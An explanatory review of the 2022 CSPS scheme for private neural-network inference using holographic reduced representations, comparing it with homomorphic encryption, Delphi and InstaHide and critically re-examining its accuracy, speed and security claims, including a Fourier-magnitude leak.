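# Private Inference with Holographic Reduced Representations: The 2022 Scheme of Alam, Raff, Oates and Holt

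## Hiding data from the computer that processes it: methods before 2022

Private inference means running a trained machine-learning model on data that the computer doing the work cannot read. For example, a user with a battery-powered camera may want to classify images with a neural network too large for the camera to run, and so rent a server. The server's operator can then see every image, read the answers and work out what the network is for, all of which the user may want to keep private. In *Deploying Convolutional Networks on Untrusted Platforms Using 2D Holographic Reduced Representations*, Alam, Raff and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to hide all of this from the untrusted computer, the third party, with little added computation. In their method, Connectionist Symbolic Pseudo Secrets (CSPS), the user scrambles each image with a random secret, the third party runs most of the network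 on the scrambled image, and the user unscrambles the result. They call the protection heuristic and stress that it is not strong encryption.

Mohammad Mahmudul Alam was a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), with Tim Oates as adviser and Edward Raff as co-adviser, and now works at Microsoft on AI agents for PowerPoint. Oates is still a professor of computing at UMBC, according to the university's website profile. Raff worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton in 2022. UMBC's profile of Raff still gives that job, but it is out of date, since *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026), a November paper on dating malware, lists Raff at the security company CrowdStrike. James Holt was at the Laboratory for Physical Sciences in Maryland in 2022 and had also moved to CrowdStrike by July 2026, according to the affiliations in *Hamm-Grams* (Everett, Raff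 and Holt, 2026).

### The one-time pad

Alam and colleagues describe their scheme as a kind of one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing power can break. To encrypt a pixel with a brightness between 0 and 255, the user draws a random key from the same range, adds it to the pixel, and subtracts 256 if the sum is over 255. A pixel of 200 with a key of 100 becomes 44. Every possible pixel value has exactly one key that turns it into 44, and all 256 keys are equally likely, so the chance of seeing 44 is 1/256 whatever the pixel was. By Bayes' rule, an eavesdropper who intercepts the 44 therefore learns nothing about the pixel. This property is called perfect secrecy, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the one-time pad has it.

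The key must be uniformly random, as long as the message, and never reused. If the user scrambles two images with the same key, an attacker can subtract one scrambled image from the other. This cancels the key and leaves the difference between the original images, which often shows recognisable outlines.

A further drawback of the pad for private inference is that the server cannot do anything useful with the result. If the network were a linear function *f*, the user could subtract *f*(key) from the server's output to recover *f*(image), since *f*(image + key) = *f*(image) + *f*(key). But neural networks alternate linear layers with non-linear steps, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After one ReLU, the equation no longer holds.

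### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is encryption that allows arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. If E encrypts and D decrypts, there are operations ⊕ and ⊗ on ciphertexts such that

D(E(*a*) ⊕ E(*b*)) = *a* + *b* and D(E(*a*) ⊗ E(*b*)) = *a* × *b*.

Additions and multiplications are enough to build any polynomial, so the server can evaluate a polynomial on data it cannot read and send back an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. The server can usually still see the model, because it holds the weights unencrypted. It can, for instance, count the classes in the last layer. The user never receives the weights but can still learn some information about the model. Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach (2018), in *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference*, cite an argument that the encryption settings leak part of the network's structure.

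Two things make the method slow. ReLU is not a polynomial, so designers have to replace it, typically with squaring. Each ciphertext also contains noise that grows with every multiplication, so deeper networks need larger ciphertexts, and every operation on them takes longer. Fully homomorphic schemes can in principle compute anything, but many practical systems use a weaker version that works only up to a depth fixed in advance, which *Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal and colleagues, 2018) describes as leveled homomorphic encryption.

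The first demonstration with a neural network was CryptoNets. Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, reached 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, at about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. That sounds fast, but the throughput comes from packing thousands of images into the same ciphertexts. A user with a single image had to wait as long as a user with a full batch, and Brutzkus and colleagues put that wait at 205 seconds. (The CSPS paper gives the cost of CryptoNets as an hour per image, which fits neither figure.)

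Brutzkus and colleagues cut the time from 205 seconds to 2.2. Faster encryption software accounted for a factor of 8.2, and the rest came from encrypting whole layers at once, where CryptoNets had used a separate message for each pixel. The same change let them run a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, for which the CryptoNets approach would have needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Each prediction still took about 12 minutes, and the network was 74.1% accurate. The system of Chou and colleagues was 76.7% accurate but took more than six hours per prediction.

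Secure multi-party computation lets two or more parties compute a function together by exchanging messages, without any of them learning the others' inputs. One building block is secret sharing, in which the user splits a number *x* into a random *r* and the remainder *x* − *r*, keeps the first and sends the second. In modular arithmetic, the share the user sends is exactly a one-time pad ciphertext. Another building block is the garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts the truth table of every logic gate and the other works through the gates with keys that each open a single row. The first party sends the keys by oblivious transfer, which lets the receiver pick one of the sender's messages and see none of the rest, while the sender does not find out which one the receiver picked.

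Protocols built from these parts can hide the user's image and answer from the server and the server's weights from the user, and they can compute ReLU exactly. However, they require a lot of communication. Chou and colleagues point to the bandwidth that garbled circuits use, and Alam and colleagues mention minutes of computation and hundreds of megabytes per prediction, over several rounds of messages. The guarantees are also somewhat weaker than those of homomorphic encryption, which relies on the difficulty of a mathematical problem. Brutzkus and colleagues note that multi-party protocols need additional assumptions, for example that the parties follow the rules.

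Delphi, which Pratyush Mishra and colleagues published in 2020, combines the two approaches and does the slow part before the user has an image to classify. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix *M*, the user first encrypts a random vector *r* homomorphically and sends it to the server. The server picks its own random vector *s* and returns *Mr* − *s*, still encrypted, which the user decrypts. When the real input *x* arrives, the user sends *x* − *r*, and the server computes *M*(*x* − *r*) + *s* with ordinary arithmetic. The user's and server's results add up to *Mx*, which neither side can compute alone. For ReLU, Delphi uses garbled circuits. It also replaces some of the ReLUs with quadratic polynomials, which require far less computation, and uses a search procedure to choose how many to replace without losing too much accuracy. Alam and colleagues, who took Delphi as the fastest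 rival to CSPS, reported that it still needed 60 megabytes of extra communication to classify one CIFAR-10 image of about 3 kilobytes.

Alam et al. object that each of these methods takes longer than running the network on the user's own machine. This defeats the purpose of renting a server to save computation. It matters less in the setting for which CryptoNets and Delphi were designed, where the server's owner also owns the model and the user has no copy to run.

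### InstaHide and its failure

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed InstaHide in 2020 in an attempt to get privacy without the cryptographic overhead. It is meant for training, not inference, and lets a user have a third party train a network on private pictures. Before sending a picture, the user blends it in random proportions with several others, some from a public collection, and then flips the signs of random pixels. The user blends the labels in the same way. The third party trains on the blends and, it was hoped, never finds out what the originals looked like.

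Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke InstaHide in a 2021 paper. Their attack first takes absolute values, which removes the effect of the sign flips. It then exploits the fact that each private picture goes into many different blends during training. The attackers trained a network to recognise when two blends share a picture, grouped the blends accordingly, and solved for the picture each group had in common, which gave recognisable versions of the originals. They also proved limits on the privacy that any scheme of this type can offer.

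Alam and colleagues discuss the attack on InstaHide because CSPS is also a fast scheme without a proof. They attribute the break to two features that CSPS does not share. First, InstaHide hid pictures behind other natural pictures, whose structure an attacker can use, whereas a CSPS secret is random noise. Second, InstaHide's third party had to learn from the blends, so the user had to hand over the mixed images in a usable state, which left only four secret numbers per image. With inference, training is over before the third party receives anything, and the user can hold back a secret as large as the image. These differences are good reasons to think that the attack on InstaHide would not work unchanged on CSPS, but they are little evidence that CSPS would resist attacks designed for it.

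### Binding and unbinding vectors

The operation that CSPS uses to apply its secret comes from research on symbols in neural networks, where privacy was not a concern. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, wanted to store structured statements, such as who did what to whom, in vectors of fixed length. Each symbol is a long list of random numbers. To tie a role to the thing that fills it, Plate combined the two vectors by circular convolution, an operation now known as binding:

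(*x* ⊛ *y*)ⱼ = Σₖ *x*ₖ · *y*ⱼ₋ₖ,

where an index that runs off one end of the list comes back in at the other. If *y* is (0, 1, 0), binding it with (1, 2, 3) gives (3, 1, 2), the same list moved along by one place. A general *y* produces a weighted sum of all such shifted copies. Every number in the result therefore depends on every number in *x*, and the result is no longer than *x* was.

Unbinding approximately reverses this. Plate's approximate inverse of *y*, written *y*\*, keeps the first number of *y* in place and reverses the order of the rest. Binding *y* with *y*\* gives a list whose first entry is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *y*. The other entries are sums of products with random signs. If the numbers in *y* are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/*n* for a list of length *n*, the first entry is near 1 and the others are near 0. Binding any vector with a list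 that has exactly 1 in first place and 0 elsewhere leaves the vector unchanged. So (*x* ⊛ *y*) ⊛ *y*\* is *x* plus noise, and the noise shrinks as *n* grows.

Noise is tolerable when the data are symbols, because a noisy result can be matched to the closest symbol in a stored list. Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as a vector of 512 numbers, the sum of a vector for eating, the agent role bound with Mark, and the object role bound with the fish. Unbinding the agent role gave a noisy vector, which Plate compared with every symbol in the list. Mark scored highest at 0.62, followed by John at 0.47. A user who wants an image back has no such list to compare it with.

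The noise is easier to understand in terms of waves. Any list of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform, written F, finds them. In an image, the waves are striped patterns. Broad stripes carry the large areas of light and shade, and fine stripes carry edges and texture. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests), which can be written together as one complex number, *r*e^(*iθ*), with magnitude *r* and phase *θ*. Sliding an image sideways, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left, changes only the phases.

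In this form binding is ordinary multiplication, one frequency at a time:

F(*x* ⊛ *y*)ⱼ = F(*x*)ⱼ · F(*y*)ⱼ.

The magnitudes multiply and the phases add. Computing the binding this way is also faster, taking about *n* log *n* steps instead of *n*². To undo the binding exactly, one divides by F(*y*)ⱼ, which means subtracting the phase *θ* and dividing by the magnitude *r*. Plate's approximate inverse subtracts the phase correctly but multiplies by *r* a second time. As a result, a frequency where *y* has magnitude 0.1 comes back at a hundredth of its proper strength, and one where *y* has magnitude above 1 comes back too strong.

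Unbinding by division is sensitive to error because a random vector has some frequencies with magnitudes close to zero. With normally distributed entries of variance 1/*n*, about one frequency in a hundred has a magnitude below 0.1, and dividing by it amplifies any error at that frequency more than tenfold. The error may come from rounding or from other pairs in the same sum. In CSPS, there is a lot of error to amplify because a neural network alters the bound image before the user unbinds it. Plate knew that exact inverses are sensitive to noise and generally preferred the approximate inverse.

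Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, removed the problem at its source. Their group included Raff, Oates and Holt, and their aim was to make binding usable inside networks that learn by gradient descent, which had not worked until then. Before using a random vector, they divide each of its Fourier coefficients by that coefficient's own magnitude:

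π(*y*) = F⁻¹( F(*y*)ⱼ / |F(*y*)ⱼ| ).

After this unit-magnitude projection every *r* equals 1, so dividing by *r* is the same as multiplying by it. The approximate and exact inverses are therefore identical, nothing is amplified, and unbinding needs only the reordered list. Plate had already described vectors with this property in 1995, calling them "unitary", and had noted that the approximate inverse is exact for them. Ganesan and colleagues added the step of imposing the property on every vector from the start, and showed how much it helps. They had trouble storing more than 10 bound pairs in one vector without the projection, but report accurate retrieval from up to 100 times as many with it.

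CSPS binds only one image with one secret, so it gains little from the extra capacity, but it depends on the exact inverse. Alam and colleagues extended the operation to two dimensions and applied the unit-magnitude projection to every secret, so that binding shifts each phase of the image by a random angle and leaves each magnitude unchanged.

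## The 2022 scheme: how it works and what it costs

Suppose a user wants to classify a photograph from CIFAR-10. The photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. CSPS handles the query as follows.

1. The user draws 3,072 random numbers from a normal distribution and applies the unit-magnitude projection to them. The result is the secret *s*.
2. The user binds the image *x* with the secret, one colour channel at a time, and sends the bound image *x* ⊛ *s* to the third party.
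3. The third party runs the large backbone network, *f*_W, and returns its output *r* = *f*_W(*x* ⊛ *s*), which is again 32 × 32 × 3.
4. The user unbinds the output with the inverse of the secret, giving *r* ⊛ *s*\*.
5. The user runs the small prediction network, *f*_P, on the unbound output to get the class, and throws the secret away.

The exchange takes one message in each direction. The third party never receives the secret or the prediction network, and each query uses a new secret.

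### A four-number example

For example, suppose the image is a row of four pixels, (4, 0, 0, 2), and the secret is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The secret's Fourier coefficients are 1, *i*, 1 and −*i*, all of magnitude 1, as the projection requires. In the binding, the first pixel contributes 4 × (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (2, −2, 2, 2). The last pixel contributes twice the secret rotated three places to the right, which is (−1, 1, 1, 1). The bound image is the sum, (1, −1, 3, 3).

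Reordering the secret gives its inverse, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Binding (1, −1, 3, 3) with the inverse restores (4, 0, 0, 2) exactly. The first pixel, for example, is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.

In a real query the third party changes the bound image before the user unbinds it. If the change is itself a circular convolution, with some set of weights *w*, this does no harm. The order of convolutions does not matter, so

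*w* ⊛ (*x* ⊛ *s*) = (*w* ⊛ *x*) ⊛ *s*,

and unbinding gives *w* ⊛ *x*, the same result as if the third party had worked on the plain image. A convolutional network consists largely of such operations, which is the main reason to expect that a secret could survive a trip through one.

The other operations in the network do cause errors. Applying ReLU to the bound image (1, −1, 3, 3) gives (1, 0, 3, 3), and unbinding that gives (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5). The correct answer is the original image, (4, 0, 0, 2), because it has no negative numbers for ReLU to change. Unbinding has turned an error of 1 in one place into an error of 0.5 in all four. Colour images have a further problem because each channel has its own secret and the network's first layer mixes the channels. The backbone therefore has to learn during training to process bound images in a way that unbinding can approximately reverse.

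### Two-dimensional binding and the U-Net

To use Plate's binding on an image, one would have to lay the rows of pixels end to end, and a pixel's neighbour below would then be 32 places away. Alam and colleagues replaced the Fourier transform with its two-dimensional version, which turns binding into a two-dimensional circular convolution:

(*x* ⊛ *s*)ₐ,ᵦ = Σ *x*꜀,𝒹 · *s*ₐ₋꜀,ᵦ₋𝒹,

where the sum runs over all rows *c* and columns *d*. In effect, the binding is one more convolutional layer at the front of the network, with the secret as its weights. Their argument is that the layers behind it, which also convolve in two dimensions, can then more easily preserve what the user needs for unbinding.

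Unbinding also requires the backbone's output to have the same shape as the secret. An ordinary image classifier shrinks the image layer by layer until only one number per class is left, so its output has the wrong shape. That output would also reveal the number of classes to the third party. Alam and colleagues therefore used a U-Net, a type of network developed for marking up biomedical images, whose output is the same size as its input. Theirs shrinks the image in four rounds, starting with 64 filters (the patterns it detects) and doubling the number after each round, and then reverses the process.

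The prediction network is much smaller. For CIFAR-10, it has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, each followed by a step that halves the width and height of the layer's output. Three fully connected layers follow, the last of which outputs ten class scores.

### Training against an adversary

If the backbone were trained only for accuracy, its output might well reveal the answer to anyone who saw it, since an answer that does not depend on the secret would be easier to produce. To prevent this, Alam and colleagues trained a third network alongside the other two. This adversarial network, *f*_A, has the same design as the prediction network but is trained to predict the class from the output *r* without unbinding.

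For each training image, the procedure draws a new secret, binds the image and runs the backbone. It then computes two losses, which measure how wrong the two small networks are: *L*_P for the prediction network and *L*_A for the adversarial network. Each small network adjusts its weights to reduce its own loss. The backbone receives the gradient of *L*_A with its sign reversed, so its own weights *W* change by

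Δ*W* = −η (∂*L*_P/∂*W* − ∂*L*_A/∂*W*),

where η is the step size. (The actual optimiser, Adam, also rescales the steps.) The backbone thus learns to help the prediction network and hinder the adversarial one. The only difference between the two is the secret, so the backbone has to produce outputs that are informative after unbinding and uninformative before it. Gradient reversal comes from work by Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues, who used it to make networks ignore differences between datasets. After training, the user discards the adversarial network.

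Training has to run on a machine the user trusts, because it uses the plain images, the labels and the secrets. Alam and colleagues trained for up to 400 passes through the data. They do not count this as part of the computation the scheme requires, although a user who lacks the computing power for inference will find training even harder.

They also plotted the unbound outputs and found that, on most datasets, these fall into eight groups, each containing a mix of classes. They could not explain why there are eight. One possible cause is that, after the projection, the numbers in each colour channel of a secret add up to either 1 or −1. When the sum is −1, binding makes the channel's average brightness negative. ReLU and similar steps treat positive and negative inputs differently, and three channels with two possible signs each give eight combinations.

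### The ablation

Alam and colleagues tested seven alternatives to CSPS on CIFAR-10 to find out which parts of the design matter. CSPS classified 78.21% of the test images correctly, compared with 57.80% for the best alternative. They concluded that the U-Net and the two-dimensional binding are both critical.

| Backbone | Binding | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | two-dimensional convolution (CSPS) | 78.21% |
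| ReZero-50 | one-dimensional convolution | 57.80% |
| ReZero-50 | VTB, improved | 54.19% |
| ReZero-50 | one-dimensional, pixels in Hilbert order | 53.81% |
| ResNet-50 | one-dimensional convolution | 53.52% |
| ReZero-50 | VTB | 52.21% |
| ResNet-50 | one-dimensional, pixels in Hilbert order | 50.87% |
| ReZero-50 | two-dimensional convolution | 49.32% |

ResNet-50 and ReZero-50 are 50-layer classifiers whose output is smaller than their input, so a small extra network shrinks the secret to the size of the output. Vector-derived transformation binding (VTB) multiplies the image by a matrix built from the secret, and the improved version makes the inverse exact. Hilbert order arranges the pixels along a winding path that keeps most neighbours close together.

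The table supports the choice of the U-Net but gives little evidence for two-dimensional binding. Every alternative uses a different backbone, so the table doesn't show how a U-Net would perform with another binding. The only fair comparison between the two kinds of convolution is on ReZero-50, where the two-dimensional version did 8.5 points worse and came last overall.

In *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024), Alam, Oberle and colleagues supplied the missing runs by testing other bindings in the CSPS architecture. With the U-Net, VTB reached 74.22% on CIFAR-10, 22 points better than with ReZero-50 and only 4 points behind CSPS. A much simpler binding, which multiplies each pixel by a random 1 or −1, reached 82.83%, beating the two-dimensional convolution. Most of the gap in the 2022 table therefore comes from the backbone. The binding can still matter a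 great deal on other data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, VTB reached only 19.59%, against 88.44% for the original CSPS.

### Accuracy

The fairest measure of what the secrets cost is the same architecture trained without binding, unbinding or gradient reversal. Alam and colleagues ran this comparison on five datasets:

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Without secrets | CSPS | User's share of the computation |
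|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 10 | 98.80% | 98.51% | 25.76% |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | 10 | 93.76% | 88.44% | 34.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 83.57% | 78.21% | 33.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 62.59% | 48.84% | 33.22% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 84 × 84 | 100 | 55.73% | 40.99% | 25.58% |

The loss in accuracy is negligible on MNIST, about 5 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and about 14 points on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which each have 100 classes. The number of classes seems to matter more than image size, since CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and Mini-ImageNet images are far larger but lose only a point more than CIFAR-100. Alam et al. argue that overfitting is not the main cause, because CSPS reached only 86.17% on the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. The network has trouble learning the task at all when a different random secret scrambles each image.

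The scheme did not scale to the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million training images. Alam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report neither the accuracy they got nor what went wrong. They point out that other private methods had not reached that scale either, and that reaching even the scale of Mini-ImageNet was new.

### The cost of averaging

Much of the error depends on the particular secret, so a user can reduce it by sending the same image several times with different secrets and averaging the predictions. Alam and colleagues found that ten queries or fewer restore almost all of the lost accuracy, though they show this in a graph without exact figures. Elsewhere they say a user with the secret can reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 51% on Mini-ImageNet, which are probably the averaged results. If so, averaging recovers about four fifths of the loss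 on CIFAR-100 and two thirds on Mini-ImageNet.

Alam et al. do not calculate how much computation repeated queries require from the user. For a single query, the user does 26 to 35% of the computation, depending on the dataset, and the third party does the rest. If the user's share is *p*, then *k* queries require *k* × *p* times as much computation from the user as running the whole network once. For ten queries, that is 2.6 to 3.5 times as much. Offloading saves the user work only if *k* is less than 1/*p*, which allows two queries on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. A user who wants the full accuracy would do better to run the version without secrets on their own device, since that takes only one run and the images never leave the device.

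Alam and colleagues argue that *k* queries should take less than *k* times as long as one, because computers process images more efficiently in batches and the delay of sending them occurs only once. They are right, but batching would have to make the user's part about three times as efficient for ten queries to break even.

A stronger objection is that the published shares may be misleading. They are probably shares of running time, because the networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10 have identical layers but their shares differ by a percentage point. On a graphics processor, small networks take longer than their arithmetic would suggest, since every layer takes a fixed time to start. The prediction network for CIFAR-10 needs about 13 million multiplications per image, while a standard U-Net of the size described, with two convolutions per round, needs more than 500 million. Measured in multiplications,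 the user's share would be about 2%, and ten queries would require about a fifth of the work of a full run. The hardware of a phone or battery-powered camera would determine which figure is closer to the truth, and Alam and colleagues report no measurements on such a device.

### The speed claims

Alam and colleagues compared CSPS with homomorphic encryption by timing both on whole datasets. Their own architecture was too complex for the encryption software, so they timed encryption on a tiny network with a single convolutional layer, whose accuracy is close to chance on every dataset except MNIST.

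| Dataset | CSPS | Homomorphic encryption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.56 seconds | 2 hours 46 minutes | 2,200 |
| SVHN | 12.44 seconds | 55 hours 32 minutes | 16,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.58 seconds | 21 hours 20 minutes | 10,100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.07 seconds | 43 hours 53 minutes | 17,400 |

On Mini-ImageNet the encrypted network did not finish a single prediction in 24 hours. The paper gives the advantage of CSPS as a factor of 290, which is much too low for all of these rows. The gap would be even larger against an encrypted network that can actually classify photographs. The CIFAR-10 network of Brutzkus and colleagues took 12 minutes per image, nearly a million times as long as CSPS.

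Alam and colleagues also compare CSPS with Delphi, a protocol that does its slow cryptography before the image arrives, and state that Delphi is 5,019 times slower. If the 7.58 seconds for CIFAR-10 covers the 10,000 test images, CSPS takes 0.76 milliseconds per image and Delphi would take 3.8 seconds. They seem to have taken Delphi's time from published results, which means the two systems ran on different hardware.

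They may also have run on different tasks. In *DELPHI*, the slides for a talk on the system, Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues report that Delphi's predecessor, Gazelle, needs about 82 seconds and 600 megabytes per prediction, and that Delphi cuts the time by a factor of 22 and the data by a factor of 9. That gives 3.7 seconds and 67 megabytes, close to the 3.8 seconds and 60 megabytes in the CSPS comparison. But the slides use CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer network, while Alam and colleagues present their figures as results for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Delphi's most efficient network lost less than 2% in accuracy compared with the unmodified one, whereas CSPS loses almost 14 points with a single query.

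A larger problem is that the two times measure different things. Delphi's 3.8 seconds is how long a user waits for one answer. The 0.76 milliseconds for CSPS is an average over thousands of images, almost certainly processed in batches, and it is too short to include sending anything over the internet, where a round trip usually takes tens of milliseconds. With a 20-millisecond round trip, a CSPS user would wait about 21 milliseconds for a single answer, making CSPS about 180 times faster than Delphi rather than 5,000 times. It would still be fast enough for live video, unlike Delphi.

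### The data claim

Alam and colleagues also say that CSPS sends 18,000 times less data than Delphi. They divide Delphi's 60 megabytes by the size of one CIFAR-10 image, about 3.3 kilobytes (200 megabytes for 60,000 images). An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which fits in one byte. The values in a bound image are fractions and can be negative, and neural networks normally store such numbers in four bytes. The third party also has to send back an output of the same size. Sending 3,072 four-byte values in each direction takes about 25 kilobytes per query, which is about 2,400 times less than Delphi. With ten queries per image, CSPS sends about 240 times less.

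Alam and colleagues nevertheless repeated the original factors of 5,000 and 18,000 in their conference slides. Alam (2024) also repeated them in *Neuro-symbolic Representations and their Applications to Deep Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the scheme.

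## The security claims of 2022 and how far the evidence supports them

In CSPS, the third party has the backbone's weights as well as every bound image and output. It also knows the images' size and number of colour channels, which is enough to tell the grey 28 × 28 digits of MNIST from colour photographs.

Alam and colleagues set out to hide the task, meaning what kind of images the user sends and what the network decides about them. They also test whether the scheme hides the content of individual images, a stronger aim that they describe as going beyond their goal. In their conference slides, they describe the aim more broadly as preventing the theft of data and models. The design offers little protection against model theft because the third party already has the backbone. If it also had labelled images of the right kind, it could bind them with its own secrets and train a replacement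 for the small prediction network.

Alam and colleagues also warn that undiscovered attacks may exist, and that anyone who strictly requires privacy should use CSPS with "high caution". But because the scheme survived attackers stronger than the one it was designed to resist, they hope that breaking it would take a scientific advance.

### Clustering

Alam et al. consider a realistic attacker to be one who has no labels and does not know the task. Such an attacker can only cluster the data and hope that images of the same class end up together. They tried five standard clustering algorithms on the backbone's outputs and on the bound images, but one had not finished on the bound images after several days. They assumed that the attacker knows the true number of classes, and scored the clusters with the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which is about 0 for chance and 100% for a perfect match. The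 highest score on the outputs was 1.51%, for MNIST, and no other dataset exceeded 0.21%. The highest on the bound images was 1.23%, for CIFAR-10.

These scores are very low, but they come without a baseline. The k-means algorithm scores over 35% on plain MNIST pixels, so CSPS clearly destroys the clusters there. On plain CIFAR-10 pixels it scores only about 5%, so CSPS had little cluster structure to destroy. Some of the zeros are also uninformative, because the HDBSCAN algorithm classed almost every image as an outlier.

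The third party has a better way to find out the task, which the 2022 experiments do not test. It can guess a type of image, bind public examples with secrets it draws itself, run them through the backbone and use those secrets to unbind the outputs. If the guess is right, the unbound outputs should separate by class much better than for the wrong type of image. Plots in the CSPS paper show the unbound outputs forming clear groups by class on MNIST. The attack requires the third party to know how CSPS works, but cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the key.

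### Classifiers trained without the secret

Alam and colleagues then considered an attacker who has the training images and their labels, knows the procedure, and lacks only the secrets. They call this attacker unrealistically strong, since it already knows the task that CSPS is supposed to hide. They trained one network to predict the class from the backbone's output and another to predict it directly from the bound image.

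| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest class | Attack on the output | Attack on the bound image | User with the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.4% | 19.72% | 81.23% | 98.51% |
| SVHN | 19.6% | 21.13% | 39.61% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 12.91% | 43.40% | 78.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 2.66% | 16.58% | 48.84% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 1% | 4.68% | 16.00% | 40.99% |

Alam et al. summarize their results by saying that such attackers reach 1.5 to 4.7 times the accuracy of random guessing. That range covers only the attack on the output, and its lower end should be 1.3, the figure for CIFAR-10. On the bound images, the attacker is 4 to 17 times as accurate as random guessing, and on CIFAR-10 it classifies more than half as many images correctly as the user does. Alam et al. still describe this as strong protection for individual images, and note that even a linear model can correctly classify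 92% of plain MNIST digits.

On SVHN, the attack on the output is only about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the digit 1. The paper compares the attack's 21.13% accuracy with a chance level of 10%, but 5,099 of the 26,032 test images are labelled 1, so an attacker who always answers "1" is right 19.6% of the time.

The third party sees both the bound image and the output, so the figures for the bound image are the ones that matter. The backbone computes its output from the bound image alone, so the output cannot contain any information about the original that the bound image lacks. Training against an adversarial network can therefore protect the user only from an eavesdropper who intercepts the reply but not the query. Evidence for even that protection is limited, because the attacking network seems to have had the same design as the adversarial network the backbone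 was trained against, and other designs might do better.

The attack on the bound images is also more realistic than its label suggests. The attacker needs only a labelled collection of similar images to bind with its own random secrets, and no secrets or answers from the user. Such collections are public for digits, house numbers and everyday objects.

### Attempts to recover the image

In two further attacks, the attacker tries to reconstruct the original picture. In the first, the attacker guesses a secret, unbinds the image with it, and adjusts the guess by gradient descent to make the result look more realistic. Realism is measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones. In the second, the attacker trains a network on examples with known secrets to predict the secret for a new query. Alam and colleagues show sample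 images from both attacks, without scores, and conclude that both failed.

Neither failed attack is strong evidence that the scheme is secure. FID compares averages and correlations over whole sets of images, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular image is right. The second attack minimises the squared distance between the predicted secret and the true one. When many secrets are consistent with the same data, a network can minimise this error by predicting their average, which does not unbind anything correctly.

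### Theorem 4.1

The paper also has a theoretical argument, Theorem 4.1, about an attacker who fits a linear model to the bound images. Such a model gives a bound image *z* the score *w* · *z*, a weighted sum of its numbers, and uses the sign of the score to choose between two classes. The theorem concerns the Rademacher complexity of these models, which measures how well they can fit random labels. If it is low, a model that does well on its *n* training examples should also do well on new ones. For weight vectors of length at most 1, the standard bound is

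complexity ≤ max ‖*z*ᵢ‖ / √*n*,

which shrinks as the attacker collects more examples.

Theorem 4.1 arrives at a bound that does not shrink. Scoring a bound image is the same as scoring the plain image with scrambled weights:

*w* · (*x* ⊛ *s*) = (*w* ⊛ *s*\*) · *x*.

Each example has its own secret, so each effectively has its own weight vector. The proof treats these *n* vectors as if the attacker could choose them independently, bounds each one as a model trained on a single example, and adds the bounds. The total is at most *n* times the length of the longest image.

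In reality the attacker chooses only one vector, *w*, and the secrets determine the rest. The extra freedom allowed in the proof can only raise the complexity, so the proof gives an upper limit, and the actual complexity could still be low. Binding with a unit-magnitude secret also doesn't change the length of an image, so the standard bound still holds and the complexity falls as 1/√*n*, as it does for plain images.

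Linear attackers fail because a secret and its negative are equally likely. This makes *x* ⊛ *s* and −(*x* ⊛ *s*) equally likely too, so the score is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the image shows. (A threshold other than zero can help slightly if one class tends to produce scores further from zero in both directions.) Squaring the score removes this protection, because the average squared score is a weighted sum of the image's squared Fourier magnitudes, which can differ from class to class. Neural networks can learn non-linear steps like this, as the 81% on bound MNIST digits suggests.

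### Fourier magnitudes

The main leak follows from the unit-magnitude projection. Since every |F(*s*)ⱼ| is 1,

|F(*x* ⊛ *s*)ⱼ| = |F(*x*)ⱼ| · |F(*s*)ⱼ| = |F(*x*)ⱼ|.

The third party can therefore compute the original image's exact Fourier magnitudes by taking one Fourier transform of the bound image. In the four-number example, the image (4, 0, 0, 2) and the bound image (1, −1, 3, 3) both have the magnitudes 6, √20, 2 and √20.

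The phases, by contrast, are completely hidden, because binding adds a uniformly random angle to each one and the user never reuses these angles. This is a one-time pad for angles, so the comparison with a one-time pad is correct for about half of the information in the image. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixel values. The third party learns all 514 distinct magnitudes of its Fourier transform, while the 510 phases and four signs remain hidden.

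It also follows that the third party learns only the magnitudes from the bound image. This explains why Alam and colleagues gained little in 2022 by training an attacker on several bound copies of the same image, each with a different secret. The attacker improved slightly on MNIST and not at all on the other datasets. Every copy has the same magnitudes, so the additional copies provided no new information.

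This derivation uses only the paper's definitions. No published attack on CSPS seems to exploit it, but such an attack would not need the scientific advance that Alam et al. hoped it would require.

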